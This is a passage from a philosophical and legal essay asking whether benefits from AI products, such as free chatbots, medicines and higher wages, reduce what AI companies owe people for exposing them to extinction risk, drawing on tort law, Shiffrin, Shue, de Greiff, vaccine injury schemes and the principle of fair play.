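However, the zero in the formula weakens these incentives for a company whose benefits exceed the risk it imposes. In the first project, the benefits exceed the risk by $50 million, so the company could impose another $50 million of risk without paying anything. It would have no financial reason to buy a $1 million safety measure that removed $40 million of risk.

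The incentive argument is also about total harms and benefits, not the girl's own claim. Porat and Posner discuss an act that does $100 of harm to one person and $80 of good to another. They think the wrongdoer should bear only the net cost of $20, but he could do that by paying the victim $100 and recovering $80 from the person who gained. The other person's gain would then not reduce the victim's compensation. A government could do something similar for AI by making companies pay for risk in full and subsidising useful research separately.

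The law already treats harms and benefits unequally in the way Bostrom and colleagues fear. Cooter and Porat (2019), in *Torts and Restitution*, point out that tort law usually makes people pay for the harm they wrongfully cause, while the law of restitution doesn't let them charge for benefits that nobody requested. Porat and Posner explain the second rule with the example of a painter who paints a stranger's house and then sends a bill. The owner may not have wanted the house painted, and a court can't easily tell what the paint job is worth to her. Because courts refuse such claims, a painter who wants to be paid has to get the owner's agreement first.

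Porat and Posner think this reasoning is weaker when the parties couldn't have bargained beforehand, as with a driver and the person he runs over. An AI company can't negotiate with eight billion people about extinction, but it already deals with every user of its chatbot and could charge them for it. If it gives the chatbot away to win customers, it has chosen not to be paid in the ordinary way. It has a better argument for credit when it publishes a scientific tool that hundreds of laboratories use to find new medicines, because it could hardly collect from every patient who recovers.

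### Burdens paid for in kind

*Takings* (1985), by the legal scholar Richard Epstein, is about when governments must compensate people whose property they take or restrict. Epstein argues that this compensation need not be money, because the benefits a rule gives someone can compensate her for the burden the same rule puts on her.

Suppose every shop on a street has a huge sign, and the town bans signs above a certain size. Most shopkeepers lose $300 of trade because their own signs are smaller, but gain $400 because their neighbours' signs no longer hide their shops, so the town owes them nothing. One shop stands in an alley, where only a tall sign can be seen from the street. Its owner loses $2,000 and gains $50, so the town still owes her $1,950.

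This view is a form of netting that counts only benefits made possible by the rule that permits the risk. The man who stores fireworks against his neighbour's wall couldn't take credit for clearing her drive, because a rule that permits fireworks has nothing to do with that. But a rule that lets companies develop advanced AI exposes the girl to the risk and also makes the chatbot possible, so a defender of the companies can say that the chatbot is payment in kind.

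Each shopkeeper on the street gains because the others accept the same limit she does, and what she loses and gains is trade. With AI, by contrast, the girl gives up some of her safety and gets help with chemistry, while the companies give up nothing comparable for her. The exchange would look more like Epstein's if the rule restrained the developers too, for example by making each one meet safety standards that protected everyone. A rule that leaves them free to take risks offers her only whatever products they choose to sell or give away.

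### How the law limits subtraction

Courts have long had to decide when a wrongdoer owes less in damages because he also benefited the victim. Their rules apply after an injury, so they don't settle what someone is owed for being exposed to a risk, but they are the most developed rules on which benefits count.

In the United States, the main rule is section 920 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow. Porat and Posner set out its text and the cases under it. A benefit reduces damages if it came from the same conduct as the harm and improved the same interest that was harmed, and only as far as the reduction is equitable. For example, if a surgeon operates on someone's ear without permission and causes pain, the court takes account of any later pain the operation prevented. But if a newspaper falsely accuses a soft-drink seller of murder and the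 publicity raises his sales, the newspaper can't subtract his extra profit from the damages for harming his reputation.

There is an exception when the harm and the benefit are both economic. If a surgeon loses patients because of a false rumour but earns large fees lecturing to the crowds it attracts, the fees reduce the damages. The word "equitable" also limits when benefits can reduce damages. A comment to section 920 explains that a wrongdoer shouldn't be able to force a benefit on someone against her will. In a 1921 Vermont case, a defendant had flooded the plaintiff's land, and the plaintiff cut and sold ice from the frozen water. The court didn't reduce the damages to account for the ice.

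The collateral source rule excludes another group of benefits. Justia's *Offsetting Payments from Collateral Sources* explains that courts traditionally ignored money an injured person received from an independent source, such as an insurance policy, even if she was paid twice. Many American states have since changed the rule. The traditional version makes most sense when the victim paid for the benefit herself, since a careless driver shouldn't profit from her insurance premiums. It also protects gifts. Porat and Posner describe a synagogue fire that led donors to give $20 million for rebuilding. If courts subtracted donations, the money would in effect go to whoever caused the fire, and people would stop giving.

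A further limit comes from compulsory purchase, in which a government takes land for a public project and has to pay the owner. If a new road takes part of a farm but gives the rest a valuable frontage, many American courts subtract the increase in value from the owner's compensation as a special benefit. If the road makes the whole district more prosperous, the courts call this a general benefit and usually don't subtract it, since the farmer's neighbours get it without giving up any land.

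### A chatbot, a cancer drug and higher wages

Suppose a company trains a powerful model that exposes everyone to some risk of death. The table shows how these limits apply to three benefits that people might already have from AI.

| Limit | Free chatbot | Cancer drug | Higher wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conduct as the risk | Yes, if it runs on the risky model | Only if the risky model helped to find it | Loosely, through employers who use the model |
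| Same interest as the one at risk | No: convenience and learning, not life | Yes: the patient's life | No, unless the claim is for lost income |
| Equitable to subtract | Arguably, since she chose to use it | Arguably, unless she paid the full price | Doubtful, since she earned them |
| Not from an independent source | Passes: the company supplies it | Usually fails: a drug firm or health service supplies it | Fails: her employer pays them |
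| Special, not general | General: anyone with a phone can use it | Special to patients with that cancer | General if all wages rise, special if only hers do |

The cancer drug comes closest to counting as part payment. In a 2013 case in Florida, a woman had taken a drug to prevent bone fractures, and it damaged her jaw and teeth. She sued its maker for failing to warn her, and the court allowed a reduction in damages for the good the drug had done her. An AI company would have a similar argument if its model endangered a patient's life and also found the drug that saved it. In most cases, though, a different firm develops the drug, tests it for years and sells it to a hospital, and the AI company would then get no credit under the collateral source rule.

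The drug also has a moral advantage over the chatbot, which helps explain the same-interest rule. The drug saves the patient from death, the same harm the company puts her at risk of, while the chatbot makes an afternoon more pleasant for someone who was already safe. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin doubts that a benefit like the chatbot's can justify harming someone without their consent.

Higher wages are the hardest benefit to count as part payment. In 1953 a Pennsylvania court refused to reduce the damages of a telephone repairman who had been hurt in a road accident and moved to a better-paid desk job. One reason was that a person may earn more through unusual effort of his own. Someone whose salary rises because she has learned to work with AI could make the same argument about her own effort.

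People who favour netting needn't accept all of these limits. Porat and Posner reject the same-interest rule. They would subtract a benefit if no third person lost an equal amount and if the wrongful conduct had made the benefit more likely in advance. The chatbot passes both tests, except for any income that human tutors lose to it. Wages are a less clear case. A nurse gains if AI makes her more productive and the hospital pays her more. But if her raise comes from the salaries of two colleagues who lost their jobs, their loss offsets her gain.

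They also see practical reasons for caution. When a benefit reduces someone's damages, she has less reason to seek it. If every hour with a chatbot cut the girl's payment, she might use it less or hide how much she used it. Porat and Posner suggest a fixed deduction in such cases, the same whatever a person gained. That would protect the girl's incentive to use AI, but it would also reduce payments to people who never use it, for benefits they don't have.

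It is also hard to measure how much a benefit is worth to the person who receives it. A car may be worth more after a repair with new parts, yet its owner might never have chosen to pay for them. A chatbot that sells for $20 a month isn't worth $20 to a girl who would pay only $5. Porat and Posner note that some writers would resolve such doubts in favour of an innocent victim and against the person at fault. Porat and Posner want courts to subtract benefits more often than they do now, but think courts are generally right to be reluctant.

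The rule about general benefits is easier to argue against for AI, because almost everyone bears the risk. Subtracting the chatbot's value from the girl's claim doesn't disadvantage her relative to anyone else with a phone, as long as shareholders' larger gains are subtracted from their claims too.

### Lowering one risk to make up for another

A company might argue that benefits make the girl's claim smaller to begin with, rather than paying off part of it. If AI medicine lowers her other risks, perhaps the company has added less danger to her life than it seems. If the medicine removed as much risk as the company imposed, she might have no claim at all.

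Barry and Cullity (2021) ask when someone can make a risky action permissible by pairing it with another that reduces the risk by the same amount. They focus mainly on people who emit greenhouse gases and pay for offsets, but they reason from simpler cases. In one, a man drives a motor boat on a river, releasing a toxin that can be expected to cause one extra cancer death in the town downstream. He also runs a machine that removes the same amount of toxin from the water as he goes. The townspeople are in no more danger than if he had stayed at home, so he has imposed no additional risk on them.

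Different people might still get cancer as a result, because the toxin enters and leaves the river at different places. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset*, answer this worry by comparing the man to someone who shakes a bag before a lottery ball is drawn to decide who will suffer a harm. Shaking the bag probably changes who is harmed without changing anyone's chances. Their argument concerns each person's prospect, meaning the harms she might suffer and how probable they are on the evidence the agent should have had when he acted.

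On this test, the girl's recovery last winter does not count in the company's favor. The only medicines that count are those that will protect her while she bears the risk or afterwards.

The protection must also go to the people who bear the risk. A man who pollutes one town's river can't justify the danger by cleaning another town's river. Suppose AI development adds 2 percentage points to everyone's chance of dying in the next ten years. AI medicine might lower that chance by 5 points for a man of seventy-five with cancer, but by only 0.1 points for a healthy girl of sixteen. Overall, his chance of dying would fall by 3 points, while hers would rise by 1.9. AI medicine would offset only a twentieth of the risk added to her, and the man's gain can't make up the rest.

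Some reductions in risk earn no credit because the person already owed them. Berkey accepts this point in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks*, a reply to Barry and Cullity, and explains it with a version of the boating case. The townspeople hire the man to clean the river, and he removes the toxin, then goes boating and puts the same amount back. A company that sells a cancer drug may be in much the same position. Patients and insurers have already paid it to reduce one danger, so it can't also use the drug to offset another danger it creates. It would have a better argument if it gave the drug away.

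Barry and Cullity also give the man no credit for stopping somebody else from doing the same thing. In another version, his neighbour is about to take an equally dirty boat trip. The man pays him to stay at home and goes boating himself. The town is in no more danger than it would have been, but Barry and Cullity think the man still acts wrongly. On this view, even an AI company that really did keep a more reckless competitor out of the market would be responsible for the whole risk it imposed in the competitor's place.

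Berkey thinks this goes too far. If a cleaning machine and the neighbour's cooperation each cost $100, the man could have made his boating permissible by running the machine, so the townspeople have much less to complain about if he pays the neighbour instead. But when no machine exists, Berkey agrees that the man may not go. He would be using his neighbour's intended wrong as an excuse for a trip that nobody should take. The AI companies' situation seems closer to this second case, since nobody knows how to remove an equal amount of extinction risk. Defences against a pandemic that could kill most of humanity might be the nearest thing to a cleaning machine, because they would protect almost everyone from a similar harm.

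The timing of the benefits also matters. Barry and Cullity admit that carbon offsets usually take effect after the emissions they are meant to cancel. They use the philosopher John Broome's estimate that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. Since the emissions stay in the air for more than a thousand years, they calculate that an average delay of one year would leave only about four hours of that loss uncancelled. A delay in AI's medical benefits could leave a much larger share of the harm uncancelled, because the danger may be concentrated in a few years. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that technology could free people from biological ageing, probably not long after superintelligence arrives. But a woman of eighty-five might bear the risk of its arrival and die before the treatment exists.

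Existing law gives little credit for reduced risks of this kind, and *Offsetting Risks*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, proposes that it should give more. Suppose someone could take an action with a one in ten chance of causing $4,000 of harm, but negligently takes one with the same chance of causing $5,000. His choice adds $100 to the expected harm, yet if the accident happens he pays the full $5,000. Under the article's proposal, he would pay $1,000, a fifth of the harm, because he also avoided the risks of the other action. By this reasoning, a company that trained a model quickly and so brought forward a life-saving drug would be liable only for the risk left after subtracting the lives its speed could be expected to save.

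Barry and Cullity think an action can still be blameworthy in some respect when its offset succeeds. They also hold that someone who could have removed a serious risk can't justify leaving it in place by spending the money on a greater good for other people. An AI company that saved $50 million on safety testing and gave the money to hospitals would still have to justify the untested model to the girl, who may never be a patient at those hospitals.

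## The view that benefits leave the claim untouched

Courts subtract some benefits from damages but not others. A stricter view is that no benefit the girl has already received from AI should reduce her claim. People can hold this view for three independent reasons. A benefit may not justify endangering someone who never agreed to the danger. She may already have paid for what she received. And the company may not have provided the benefit as compensation.

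### Gold from the air

Shiffrin (1999), in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, imagines a rich man, Wealthy, who wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island. They already live comfortably, and he has no way to ask their permission. He flies over and drops gold cubes worth $5 million each. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks the arm of a man named Unlucky. Unlucky keeps the gold and admits that he is better off overall, but he isn't sure he would have agreed beforehand, since the cube could have killed him. Shiffrin thinks Wealthy still has to answer for the injury.

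She contrasts Wealthy with someone who breaks a drowning person's arm while rescuing her. The philosopher Joel Feinberg had used the rescue to argue that benefits can cancel harms. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he thought the broken arm wasn't genuinely harmful because the rescue outweighed it, so the rescued person shouldn't ask for compensation. By that reasoning, Wealthy didn't harm Unlucky either, since most people would rather have $5 million and a broken arm than neither.

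Shiffrin explains the rescue differently. The rescuer does harm the swimmer, but she prevents a greater harm, whereas Wealthy confers what Shiffrin calls a pure benefit, a good that doesn't also remove or prevent a harm. In her view, a doctor may break an unconscious patient's arm to save his life, but not to give him a superb memory or twenty extra IQ points.

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

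1. Breaking someone's arm harms her, even if she gets something more valuable at the same time.
2. Preventing a greater harm to her can justify harming her without her consent, but giving her a pure benefit can't.
3. The same is true of exposing her to a serious risk of harm.
4. Many of the things people get from AI are pure benefits.

It follows that those benefits don't justify exposing her to the risk. Shiffrin accepts something like the third premise, since her article also objects to imposing risks that aren't needed to avert a greater harm. But the premise has to be limited to serious risks. An ice cream van slightly endangers pedestrians to provide a pure benefit, and a rule against that would stop much of the traffic that Hansson wanted to permit. Even a 1 percent risk of human extinction would presumably be serious enough.

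Entertainment and convenience are clearly what Shiffrin calls pure benefits. A picture of a cat in a spacesuit, or a quicker way to write an email, gives someone a small pleasure or a free half-hour without saving her from harm. A drug that cures an otherwise fatal cancer is a different kind of benefit because it prevents a serious harm.

The girl's chemistry lessons are harder to classify. Shiffrin counts useful knowledge among the pure benefits, but if the lessons get the girl into nursing school and out of poverty, the chatbot has helped to remove a harm. Economic growth can also provide both kinds of benefit. It might buy a lawyer in Oslo a second holiday and a family in rural Chad clean water, and only the lawyer's gain would be a pure benefit.

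Even medicine justifies the risk only if it prevents a greater harm than the company might cause, and both harms threaten the same person. Compared with the older drug, the girl's antibiotic spared her only two days of fever, a much smaller harm than losing her life. The case would be very different for a patient whom the new antibiotic saved and no older drug could have.

Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery is also an argument about preventing harm, in his case death from disease and old age. Shiffrin's distinction therefore doesn't rule out his case, although it excludes anything he might add about wealth and pleasure. His case still faces the problem of consent. The rescuer acts without permission because a drowning person can't discuss the matter, whereas an AI company can put a question to millions of users within a day.

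Shiffrin's example is more convincing as a case that Wealthy needed permission than as a case that he owes payment. Suppose Unlucky's treatment costs $20,000. Wealthy could point out that Unlucky can pay this out of his gold and have $4,980,000 left. Many readers will still want Wealthy to pay, but perhaps only because all the other islanders have $5 million and no injury. If Unlucky lived alone on the island and Wealthy dropped a single cube, Wealthy would still owe him an apology, but less clearly another $20,000. An extinction risk is closer to this second version, since it spares nobody. A defender of Shiffrin can answer that Wealthy broke the arm and should pay to mend it, however many people live on the island, and the example doesn't settle this disagreement.

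Using the argument to support a windfall share raises a further difficulty. A cheque is also a pure benefit to a person who is already comfortable. If no pure benefit could count against a risk claim, money couldn't either, and compensation would be impossible. So the argument has to allow that $600 paid to the girl for bearing the risk can count against her claim even though $600 worth of free software can't. The difference must come from how she got the software or why the company provided it.

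### Benefits people have already paid for

The political philosopher Henry Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), considers a similar dispute about climate change. Industrialisation made some countries rich and damaged the atmosphere for everybody. Spokespeople for the rich countries reply that poor countries gained too, because they got medicines and technologies sooner than they could have developed them alone. Shue thinks we can decide what is fair without settling the long argument over how large those gains were, because whatever benefits the poor countries received, "they have mostly been charged for." The exception is what he calls a relative trickle of aid, and many poor countries went deeply into debt to pay for the rest.

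The argument depends on treating the buyer's payment as settling everything owed for the product. Suppose a firm sells a clinic an X-ray machine for $40,000 and also poisons the clinic's well. The firm still owes compensation for the well, and it can't count the machine toward that compensation because the clinic has already paid for the machine. Shue says that the price charged settles the account for what was sold.

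Shue also holds that when someone gains an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent, they may demand that she carry extra burdens at least as large as that advantage. This measures what is due by what the person who caused the problem gained, whereas netting starts from what the victim lost. On the netting view, each subscription an AI company sells may reduce what it owes, because another customer has benefited, while on Shue's view a profitable subscription increases what it owes, because it adds to the company's advantage.

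Shue stresses that everyone bears the damage to the atmosphere, while the benefits have gone overwhelmingly to those who became rich in the process. Similarly, an extinction risk from AI would fall on everyone, while the profits would go mainly to shareholders and staff.

His argument applies most directly to a man who pays $20 a month for a chatbot, since he has bought it as he might buy a newspaper. The girl is charged nothing, but the company may still gain from her use. If the free version carries advertising, the company sells her attention. If it trains its next model on her conversations, she is supplying material it might otherwise have to buy. Suppose it costs $3 a month to serve her, advertisers pay $2 to reach her, and her data are worth 50 cents. The company is then giving her 50 cents a month, and even this may be an investment in a future customer. A laboratory that puts a scientific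 tool online for anyone to use, without charge or advertising, has a much better claim to have given something away, and its gift corresponds to Shue's trickle of aid.

The best reply appeals to consumer surplus. If the man would have paid up to $50 a month for his $20 chatbot, he is $30 a month better off. The same was true of many things that poor countries bought. A vaccine that cost a clinic a dollar might save a child whose parents would have given everything they owned for it. Shue's reasoning shows that the seller has been paid, but not that the buyer gained nothing beyond the price.

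That is correct, but it doesn't follow that the seller can claim the surplus as a payment. Suppose a burst pipe is about to do $3,000 of damage to a woman's house. A plumber stops the leak for $200 but carelessly ruins a floor that costs $500 to replace. She is $2,800 ahead on the repair, but he still owes her $500. When they agreed on $200, they settled how to divide the gain from his work. If her surplus could cancel his debt, he would in effect be collecting $700 for a job they had priced at $200.

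A defender of the AI companies can narrow the reply to the part of the surplus that exists because of the risk, the part with the strongest case for being offset against the claim. If a slower and safer developer would have had to charge $35 for the same chatbot, the man's surplus at $20 is $30 instead of $15. The extra $15 a month comes from the company's saving on safety, and he hasn't paid for it. But he didn't agree to accept more danger for a lower price. Similarly, a restaurant that stopped repairing its refrigerators and took a dollar off every bill would have a poor defence if a customer fell ill. And people who never use the chatbot bear the same danger without the discount.

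Shue's argument thus excludes most of the value of products that people buy, but it does not exclude certain benefits that nobody charged for. For example, a patient may recover because her doctor read a paper by a researcher who used a free AI tool. The patient paid the doctor, and perhaps the researcher through her taxes, but none of them paid the toolmaker.

### Benefits that nobody gave as compensation

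Even if a company does give the girl something at its own expense, she might say that it was a gift, or a way to attract customers, and that she has not yet been compensated for the risk.

Governments face this objection after civil wars and dictatorships, when they owe redress to people whom soldiers or police tortured, and offer clinics and roads. In 2008, the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) published guidance on reparations programmes for such situations, in which courts can't hear every victim's case. Pablo de Greiff, then the UN's special rapporteur on truth, justice and reparation, explained in a 2014 report to the UN why general development programmes don't count as reparations.

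De Greiff takes the example of a hospital that a government builds in the name of reparation. Victims will use it, but so will everyone else. Citizens also have a right to basic services whether or not anybody has tortured them, so the government is giving the victims something it already owed them. They might get their hospital before other districts do, but that advantage disappears once every district has one. De Greiff also thinks reparations should give victims reason to believe that institutions take the violation of their rights seriously. His successor's 2023 report to the United Nations adds that development programmes acknowledge neither the harm nor anyone's responsibility for it.

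Victims have sometimes turned down money for this reason. In 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work. Five years later the South Korean government announced that a public foundation would pay instead, using donations from Korean firms and any contributions the Japanese companies chose to make. Victims rejected the plan, which required neither money nor an apology from the Japanese companies. The 2023 report also describes Kenyan veterans of the Mau Mau uprising who had survived torture and sued the United Kingdom. Britain first offered development aid, but in the final settlement it paid compensation, agreed to build a memorial and issued a statement of regret.

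On this argument, a benefit counts as compensation only if people receive it because of what someone did to them, and the provider acknowledges that reason. The girl's chatbot meets neither condition, since the company offers it to anyone with a phone in order to build a business, and nothing on the screen connects it with a risk to her life.

The comparison is inexact. De Greiff's hospital fails partly because people who suffered nothing can use it, whereas everyone who uses a chatbot also bears the risk from AI. The chatbot fails because it doesn't reach people who bear the risk but have no phone. A fund that paid every living person the same sum would reach everyone at risk, but only an acknowledgement would distinguish it from a general anti-poverty programme. O'Keefe and colleagues didn't propose their windfall clause as compensation for risk, so on this view a company might sign it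 and pay in full without compensating anyone.

De Greiff requires the size of the payment to match the gravity of the violation and its consequences for the victims, so acknowledgement alone is not enough. Otherwise, a company could add a line of acknowledgement to its website and declare the debt settled.

One can object that a person can make good a loss whatever his intentions. For example, a man kicks a ball through his neighbour's window without noticing. The next day, while clearing out his garage, he gives her a spare pane of glass that happens to fit. She would seem greedy if she then asked him for another.

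But the example supports the reply less than it seems to. The man was clearing out his garage anyway, so if he had kicked the ball elsewhere, she would now have an unbroken window and a spare pane. She is one pane worse off than that. If he had brought the glass because he saw the hole, it would have fully replaced what she lost. His reasons matter because they show what she would have had without the damage. A company that gives chatbots away to win customers would be just as keen to do so if its models were safe. So the girl can say that if the company had found a safe way to build the chatbot, she would have had it without the risk, and that it therefore doesn't compensate her for the risk at all.

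The reply is stronger against the demand for acknowledgement. In Peru, a cash programme for poor families relied partly on a truth commission's map of the regions with the worst abuses. It was a development programme, but according to the 2023 report, some victims took the money as recognition of what they had suffered. People can evidently feel that a payment answers their claim even when the government hasn't formally said it does.

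Acknowledgement may also matter less for AI risk than it does after torture. The UN guidance deals with gross violations of human rights, and a torture victim may care more about hearing the state admit what it did than about the money. A risk claim may be closer to an unpaid bill, which the debtor can settle just by paying. Still, if the girl doesn't know that the chatbot is supposed to compensate her for a risk, she can't object that $60 a year is too little.

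### A test from vaccine injuries

Vaccine injury schemes are a good test of these arguments because the injection that injures someone also protects her. Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, the United States pays people seriously injured by certain vaccines, even when nobody was at fault. A successful claimant can recover medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The money comes from a tax on each dose. Since 1979, Britain has paid a fixed sum to people severely disabled by a vaccine.

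Neither scheme deducts anything for protection against disease. The American law does exclude medical costs that an insurer or a public health programme will cover, to avoid paying for them twice. Congress therefore deducted only payments that deal with the injury itself.

This counts against Feinberg's reasoning about the drowning swimmer. A vaccine prevents a greater harm, and the patient or her parents have usually agreed to it, so it is easier to justify than anything Wealthy did. Yet if it paralyses a child, few people would tell the parents that her immunity to measles counts as partial compensation. The benefit justifies giving the vaccine but doesn't remove the duty to compensate for the injury. Shue similarly separates the two questions when he says that it is fair to hold people responsible for damage they couldn't have foreseen, but not to punish them for it.

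The most likely explanation is that millions of other children got the same protection and stayed healthy. The injured child suffered a harm that they escaped, and her immunity does not make up for that difference. The rescue case has no such comparison group, and the swimmer's only alternative was to drown.

When nearly everyone else has had a measles vaccine, a child's own dose may give her little benefit, because the disease can hardly spread. Someone who favours netting could therefore explain the schemes by saying that there is little benefit to subtract. But the American scheme also covers injuries from tetanus vaccines, which protect only the people who receive them, because people catch tetanus from contaminated wounds and not from one another.

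The schemes are still imperfect evidence about what people are owed. Congress acted when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the vaccine business, and it wanted them to stay. A government might also pay the injured generously so that other parents keep vaccinating their children.

Vaccine injury schemes are even weaker evidence about claims based on exposure to risk alone. Suppose a vaccine has a one in a million chance of causing an injury that costs $300,000, and its protection is worth $10,000 to each person who has it. If officials subtracted the value of the protection from an injured woman's payment, she would still get $290,000, so the deduction would make little difference. An uninjured woman's expected loss from the risk is 30 cents, and the protection is worth more than 30,000 times as much. The schemes pay her nothing, and hardly anyone thinks this is unfair to her.

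There are several possible reasons for that. The vaccine's protection may cancel a claim worth 30 cents, or she may have given up the claim when she agreed to the injection. Perhaps exposure to a risk that never materialises doesn't create a claim. Or the scheme itself could be her compensation, since a promise of $300,000 if the vaccine injures her is worth 30 cents before the injection. The first explanation supports the view that benefits offset risk claims. The others are compatible with the view that benefits leave such claims untouched, and the design of the schemes doesn't show which explanation is correct.

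An AI company could pay into a similar fund for patients its diagnostic software injures. By analogy with vaccines, the fund shouldn't pay a patient less because the software had caught an earlier illness. But such a fund couldn't compensate anyone after human extinction, so the girl's claim over extinction can only be for her exposure to the risk, and the vaccine schemes pay nothing for exposure alone.

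## Whether taking the benefits creates a duty to bear the risk

A defender of AI companies can argue that by taking the benefits, the girl joined a shared project, and that people who join a project have to bear its burdens. If he is right, she has no claim for the risk imposed on her, so he doesn't need to show that her benefits compensate her for it.

### The principle of fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the idea behind this argument in 1955. When people run a joint enterprise by rules that limit their freedom, those who have followed the rules have a right that others who benefited follow them too. In 1964 the political philosopher John Rawls called this the principle of fair play. He applied it to just schemes of cooperation that benefit their members. Such a scheme needs nearly everyone to cooperate and requires some sacrifice from each, but a person who shirks can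 still enjoy the benefits. Rawls held that anyone who has accepted those benefits has a duty to do his part.

Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, describes a community that bans watering lawns in the evening to preserve water pressure. The pressure would hold even if half the members ignored the ban, so one man who waters his lawn in the evening harms nobody. He still treats his neighbours unfairly, because he takes advantage of their restraint. Simmons concludes, contrary to Rawls, that shirking can be unfair even when a scheme doesn't need nearly everyone's cooperation.

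Philosophers have mostly used the principle to explain why citizens should obey the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) finds an early version in Plato's *Crito*, where Socrates refuses to escape from prison partly because he would be free-riding on other Athenians' obedience. Applied to AI, the argument would run:

1. The development of advanced AI is a just cooperative scheme that benefits its members.
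2. One of its burdens is a risk of catastrophe, which the members share.
3. A person who uses AI has accepted the scheme's benefits.
4. Anyone who accepts the benefits of such a scheme must carry her share of its burdens and may not demand payment for doing so.

It follows that a user may not demand payment for the risk. Someone who has never used AI could still demand it.

The fourth premise is plausible for small schemes, but the other premises are much harder to defend. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, describes a potluck supper to which each neighbour brings a dish. One neighbour, Elvira, would do wrong if she ate the others' food and brought nothing, and presumably also if she brought a pie and charged everybody for it.

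### A cooperative scheme or a business

Simmons holds that people with no common purpose and no awareness of cooperating are not part of a cooperative scheme. He doubts that even democratic states qualify, since citizens commonly think they buy public services from the government with their taxes. Richard Dagger, a defender of fair play, replies that people can actively take part in a cooperative practice without being fully aware of the obligation they are taking on.

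This reply may work for citizens who vote and serve on juries, but a chatbot user is the customer of a company that expects nothing from her on behalf of its other users. If she pays for the service, her payment already covers what she owes for it. A group of volunteers who built a model together, took turns maintaining it and shared the results would be a much better example of a scheme.

If the girl has a duty of fair play, she owes it to the rest of the public rather than to the company. In Hart's account, the duty is owed to the members who have already carried their share of the burdens. The company's engineers draw salaries, and its investors put in money hoping for a profit. The rest of the public, including villagers who own no phone, have borne the risk without pay. A duty to them gives the company no reason to refuse to pay either the girl or the villagers.

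Rawls also required the scheme to be just. Simmons drops this condition, because even the members of a criminal conspiracy can treat one another unfairly. He suggests that people should bear burdens in proportion to the benefits the scheme allots them, but admits that this can't fully work when everyone has to bear the same burden. Extinction is such a burden. In the earlier example, the shareholder gained about 9,000 times as much from AI as the girl did, but the catastrophe would kill them both. The company can't give her a smaller share of the danger, so it could make the burdens more proportionate only by giving her money. On this reading, the principle of fair play supports a windfall share.

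### A burden or a by-product

Klosko's main example is Alicia, who lives in a well-defended country and has to begin two years of military service when she turns eighteen. The rules specify what she must do, and her service helps produce the defence she enjoys. If everyone stopped serving, the country would have no army.

The girl's exposure to risk doesn't produce anything. Her chatbot would explain chemistry just as well if the risk disappeared. The risk therefore seems more like smoke from a factory than like military service, where people's exposure to danger helps protect the country.

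A defender of the companies can reply that making AI safe takes time and money, so the public's tolerance of the risk does help produce cheaper AI sooner. But the same is true of most pollution, since a factory can sell its goods for less if it doesn't have to filter its smoke. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick would permit a polluting activity whose benefits exceed its costs, but he thinks the people who benefit should compensate those who suffer from it. An airport or airline might soundproof nearby houses and pay for any value they still lose, with passengers ultimately covering the cost. Similarly, a subscriber might pay more for her chatbot so that the company could compensate everyone at risk, including her.

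Charles Fried, a legal scholar, came closer to treating risk as a shared burden. He suggested people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, because each would gain the same freedom to pursue his own ends. Nozick thinks it would be fairer to pay people for each risk, though the payments would be very hard to administer. He points out that a child who dies from one of these risks never gets a comparable benefit. Fried's exchange is also a bad one for the girl, because she has no use for the freedom to train a dangerous model.

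An extinction risk also differs from military service because nobody can use AI and leave the risk to others. Klosko imagines a similar case, a country that can defend itself only if every citizen contributes. The principle of fair play would not apply there, because nobody could enjoy the defence while leaving the work to others. The girl already bears as much of the extinction risk as anyone, so she isn't a free rider. Her demand for payment might still be unfair if she wanted money that others in her position wouldn't get, but a fund for everyone would avoid that.

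### Benefits that arrive unasked

Nozick rejects the principle of fair play altogether. He imagines that some of your neighbours find a public address system and decide to entertain the neighbourhood with it. They assign each adult one day to play records, read the news and tell stories. You sometimes open your window and enjoy listening. After 138 days your turn comes, but you would rather have no broadcasts than give up a day for them. Nozick thinks you plainly don't have to take your turn.

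The natural repair is to require people to contribute only when a scheme is worth more to them than their share of the work. Nozick thinks even this isn't enough, because you might want the neighbours to broadcast something else, and taking your turn would make their programme harder to change. Someone who wants slower and safer AI development could likewise object that a duty to bear the risks of the present kind would make it harder to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who have obligations to a scheme may still try to transform it. They could presumably do so by asking for compensation, since companies that had to pay for risk would have a reason to reduce it.

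Nozick also describes a man who throws books into people's houses and then demands money for them. The man has even less right to payment if he throws the books for exercise, or if they land there as a side effect of something else. A company that gives away a chatbot to attract customers is in a similar position, because it has its own reason for the gift.

The law of restitution mostly agrees, so the painter who bills a stranger usually can't collect, but there are exceptions. A doctor who treats an unconscious stranger can generally recover a reasonable fee, since the patient couldn't be consulted and would almost certainly have agreed. Someone who pays the wrong person by mistake can usually get the money back. A woman who watches a builder put up a wall for her, knowing that he expects payment, may have to pay if she could easily have stopped him.

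None of these exceptions helps the AI companies much. Unlike the doctor, they can ask their users, and they don't give away chatbots by mistake. The woman with the wall is a closer match, but she knows the builder expects something from her. Even when an exception applies, the recipient owes only the value of the service. That debt is separate from the risk, just as the plumber's fee was separate from the ruined floor.

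### Accepting and receiving

Simmons thinks Nozick's examples fail because the people in them have received benefits without accepting them. He illustrates the distinction with a mad doctor who kidnaps a man and injects him with an experimental drug. The drug makes the man stronger and more intelligent, so he has benefited, but it would be absurd to say he accepted the benefit.

Jones's case is different. His neighbourhood's water has turned yellow and tastes bad, so a majority votes to dig a well. Jones angrily refuses to take part. After the others have dug and paid for the well, he takes water home from it every night. Simmons thinks Jones now has a duty to contribute, even though he never consented to the scheme.

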